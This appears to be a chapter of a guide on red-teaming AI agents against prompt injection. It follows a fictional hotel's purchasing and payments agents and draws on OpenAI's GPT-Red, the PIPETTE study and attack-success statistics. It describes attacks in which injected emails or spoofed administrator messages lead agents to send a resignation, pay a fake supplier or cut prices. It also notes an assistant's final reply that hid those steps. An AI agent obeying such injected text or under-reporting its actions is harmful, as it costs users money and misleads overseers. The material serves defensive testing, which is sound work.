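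Human testers can find attacks that aren't in any test set. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that competitions such as Gray Swan's are especially useful for models that already resist known attacks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human experts for attacks that take several steps or depend on context. For example, a tester who knows the hotel trade might know that urgent orders are normal before a holiday weekend and test whether the assistant is less careful then. But experts are expensive and can try only a limited number of attacks.

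Automated attackers can try many versions of an injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one that OpenAI trained to attack its browser agent. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the browser agent on it. The simulator then returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which the attacker uses to revise the injection. The attacker can repeat this many times before choosing a final version.

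This attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked the browser agent to write an out-of-office reply. An email in the inbox caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company's later attacker, GPT-Red, found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a replica of the Gray Swan competition, compared with 13% for people. Part of that advantage comes from access to the target. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in the technical paper, *GPT-Red*, that an ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better once it could practise on the target.

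Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, and few other companies could match its training, which used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models. Other testers can use public tools such as Microsoft's PyRIT. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, PyRIT can score an attack by the agent's tool calls instead of its text.

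The hotel company uses all three methods. The fixed tests find nothing. A human tester then poses as a supplier whose bank details have changed. The assistant adds the new account to the approved list, and the payments agent sends £900 of pretend money to it. Finally, the testers use an automated attacker to look for other ways to cause the same harm.

### Recording, repairing and testing again

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends recording the whole run, including intermediate tool calls, anything the agent reads from or writes to memory, and messages between agents. In its final reply, the hotel assistant said only that it had paid an invoice. The full record shows the email, the change to the approved list, the request to the payments agent and the payment. Testers should also record the exact model, instructions and settings so that others can repeat the run.

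The record suggests that a simple repair is to stop the assistant from editing the approved list. After this change, the testers replay the successful attack, then try other routes to the same harm, such as an attachment or a saved note. They also rerun the 50 ordinary tasks. The purchasing manager now has to add new suppliers, and the company decides that the resulting delay is acceptable.

A developer that controls its own model can also retrain it. When OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of injections, OpenAI trained a new version of its browser agent against them and strengthened the surrounding safeguards. But collecting more successful attacks for training doesn't always produce a safer agent.

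### PIPETTE and the value of variety

In November 2026, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues) compared two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both attacked the small model Qwen3-4B on the same 560 practice tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once. RL-Hammer found 4,282 and broke 33.39%.

The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They tested both copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, with three attack methods that neither had seen in training. One method used prewritten injections, and the other two revised their injections over about 250 attempts. The highest attack success rate across the three methods was 47.5% against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% against the copy trained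 on RL-Hammer's.

He and colleagues think the larger collection had too little variety. Once an attack tool finds a working strategy, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it can earn more reward by reusing that strategy on other tasks. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer met its own variety measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist that trick and little else.

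PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, rewards new strategies instead. A language model describes how each working attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. PIPETTE then finds a small set of recurring strategies that can be combined to account for these descriptions. Another language model rates how fully the known strategies explain each new attack, which gives a score *E* between 0 and 1. The attack tool receives this bonus:

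*S* × (1 − *E*)

*S* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. A working attack gets a bonus of 0.1 if known strategies almost fully explain it (*E* = 0.9), and 0.8 if they barely explain it (*E* = 0.2). PIPETTE regularly adds newly found strategies to the set, so the tool can't keep getting the bonus for the same discovery.

The table shows worst-case rates for two models and two training methods, with the number of hijacked tasks out of 40 in brackets. Supervised training teaches the model to copy the actions it took when there was no attack.

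| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) | 20.0% (8) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) | 2.5% (1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) | 10.0% (4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) | 5.0% (2) |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only the first gap, of eight tasks, is large. The other gaps are one or two tasks, and one of them favours PISmith. Even the eight-task gap would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance if the two results came from independent samples. The Llama results also provide little evidence about the effect of the number of attacks, because the two tools found similar numbers on that model (1,783 and 1,671).

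PIPETTE's attacks produced the best defence in all four comparisons, which is stronger evidence that variety helps. PIPETTE also found the most attacks, including 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, so a large collection isn't harmful in itself. But the tools differed in sampling as well as variety, and He and colleagues don't claim that variety explains the whole difference.

The 40 tasks were also unusually vulnerable. The researchers chose them because simple attacks had already worked on an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the attack success rates don't generalize to all of AgentDojo. The attacking model was small, and nobody has checked the language model's novelty ratings against human judgement.

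PIPETTE's second part trains the agent to check whether a tool result contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. With both parts, prewritten attacks on the two small models in AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. The methods that revised their attacks succeeded on between 0% and 10% of the 40 tasks on the three models tested. Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up slightly from 61.86%, so the added safety did not come from refusing ordinary tasks.

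Wallace and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained an attacker against a single model. It often settled on a narrow class of strategies, so they trained GPT-Red against many models at once. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) suggests asking vendors that advertise thousands of successful test attacks how many of those were really the same attack. The hotel company's testers therefore group their successful attacks by method and report the number of methods as well as the total.

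### Measuring the results

After the first repair, the hotel company's testers make 15 attempts at each of 20 scenarios, or 300 in total. They also place attacks in the material for the 50 ordinary tasks.

| Measure | Result | What it helps the company decide |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 12 of 300 (4%) | Whether one version is safer than another |
| Scenarios broken within 15 attempts | 3 of 20 (15%) | Which weaknesses to repair |
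| Ordinary tasks completed under attack | 41 of 50, compared with 46 without attacks | Whether an attacker can disrupt work |
| Attacker's cost | Six hours of expert work before the first success | Who could afford the attack |
| Greatest possible loss | £15,000 in payments over a weekend | Which limits to tighten |

All 12 successes came from three scenarios, so the company knows which scenarios to investigate. The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. When CAISI tried each of its five malicious tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

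A published attack success rate also differs from the chance that a real company will suffer a breach. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this distinction about OpenAI's indirect prompt-injection tests, in which attacks succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time against three versions of GPT-5.6. The chance of a breach also depends on how often people attack the agent and what other safeguards it has. Wallace and colleagues note that some of their tests leave out system-level safeguards, which makes the attack success rates higher than real attackers would achieve. Testing with the safeguards on and off shows how much protection they add.

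An agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run, so the hotel company also counts runs in which the assistant completed the purchase and the attack failed.

When testers estimate what an attack requires, they should include failed attempts, computing time and any inside knowledge they had. Six hours of expert work might be too much for a theft of £200. But if many companies use the same assistant, a criminal could reuse that work against all of them.

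### What 300 failed attacks can show

The company repairs the three weaknesses, and its testers try another 300 attacks. None succeeds. If each attack has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures is:

(1 − *p*)^300

If an attack's true success rate is 1%, the probability that 300 independent attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. Testers who see no successes in 300 attempts can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%, but they can't conclude that it is zero. In general, *n* failures with no successes give a 95% upper limit of approximately 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures.

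A 1% attack success rate can still be too high, because an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation also overstates the company's certainty if the attempts resemble each other. In the extreme case, each scenario either always fails or always works, so 15 attempts at it reveal no more than one. The 300 attempts would then amount to only 20 independent tests, and the upper limit would be about 14% of scenarios. Three hundred rewordings of one trick have the same problem. The limit also applies only to the kinds of attack tested, so a better attacker might have a much higher success rate.

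### Tests for several agents

Microsoft's network experiment produced attacks that appear only when several agents interact, so the hotel company's testers also attack the purchasing assistant and the payments agent together. They count an attack as successful only if the harm occurs at the end of the chain.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests testing whether a handoff between agents can pass a permission check and still give them more power together than they have separately. For example, the purchasing assistant can mark an order as delivered, and the payments agent can pay approved suppliers for delivered orders. Neither permission looks dangerous on its own, but together they might let a dishonest supplier get paid for towels that never arrived.

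To trace such a failure, the software keeps provenance logs that link every message to the earlier message, file or tool result that prompted it, even across saved notes and later sessions. A unique marker like the one in *Kill-Chain Canaries* also helps, but an agent may drop the marker when paraphrasing an email.

The testers also create an account in the finance director's name and three fake suppliers that confirm each other's claims. They check whether the software verifies who sent each message and whether the agents treat the three suppliers as independent sources.

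The test copy needs simulated supplier agents because the real ones belong to other companies. It also needs a cap on messages and model calls, and no connection to outside systems. Otherwise, a message that makes agents forward it could spread outside the test or run up a large bill.

### Tests for money

OpenAI used GPT-Red to test economic attacks on an agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red first practised on a simulation, then attacked the live agent, using false information to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered an item costing more than $100 and offered it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. Attacks developed on a good simulation can therefore work on the real system, which is a reason to start with a simulation. A live test can affect real customers and should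 come last, if at all.

The hotel company's testers can measure its greatest possible loss even if none of their injections succeed. They take the agent's place in the copy and make tool calls with the agent's permissions. They try one payment above £1,000, several smaller payments that together exceed the daily limit, and simultaneous requests from both agents. They also try to change the limits. The payment system should block these attempts even if the agents don't.

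The limits hold, but nobody checks the payments between Friday evening and Monday morning. An attacker could spend £5,000 on each of three days, which gives the £15,000 in the table. The figure covers only payments, so the company needs to add unpaid orders and the computing bill.

A false payment does less damage if staff can reverse it, so the testers measure how long staff take to notice the payment, stop any others and recover the money. A simulated bank can't show how quickly the real one would respond, so the company arranges with its bank to rehearse a reversal using a small transfer between the company's own accounts.

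Some tests should contain no injected instructions, since an agent can lose money without them. In these tests, a fictional seller falsely claims that stock is running out, charges double the reference price or publishes an endless catalogue. The testers record how much the agent overpays and how much model time it uses.

Ma and colleagues found that the wording of the user's request also matters, and OpenAI advises people to give its browser agent specific tasks. The hotel company therefore repeats some attacks with both a narrow request, such as buying 200 white towels, and a broad one, such as dealing with all the suppliers' emails.

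### The report and the next test

The report should give another team enough information to repeat the test: the agent's exact version and settings, the attacker's knowledge and access, the number of attempts, and the safeguards that were on. It should also list the inputs, tools and agents that nobody tested. The full records of successful attacks should go in a restricted file, because they could help a real attacker.

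*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends sorting findings into immediate mitigations, structural changes and accepted risks. For the hotel company, removing the assistant's access to the approved list was an immediate mitigation. A structural change would be to have separate software confirm deliveries before the payments agent pays. If the company keeps its weekend payment limit, the possible £15,000 loss is an accepted risk, and the report should name the person who accepted it.

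*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends turning every successful attack into an automatic test that each new version must pass before release. It also warns that an agent that passes can later fail after a change to its model, tools or instructions. New permissions, payment limits and connected agents are equally good reasons to retest. The company running the agent should also schedule regular tests, since a supplier may change its software without notice.

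The saved tests are not enough when the agent gains a new input. If the hotel company lets its assistant buy from an online marketplace, every old test might still pass, but none of them covers the marketplace's customer reviews, which anyone can write. The testers have to add the reviews to their list of inputs and design attacks for them.
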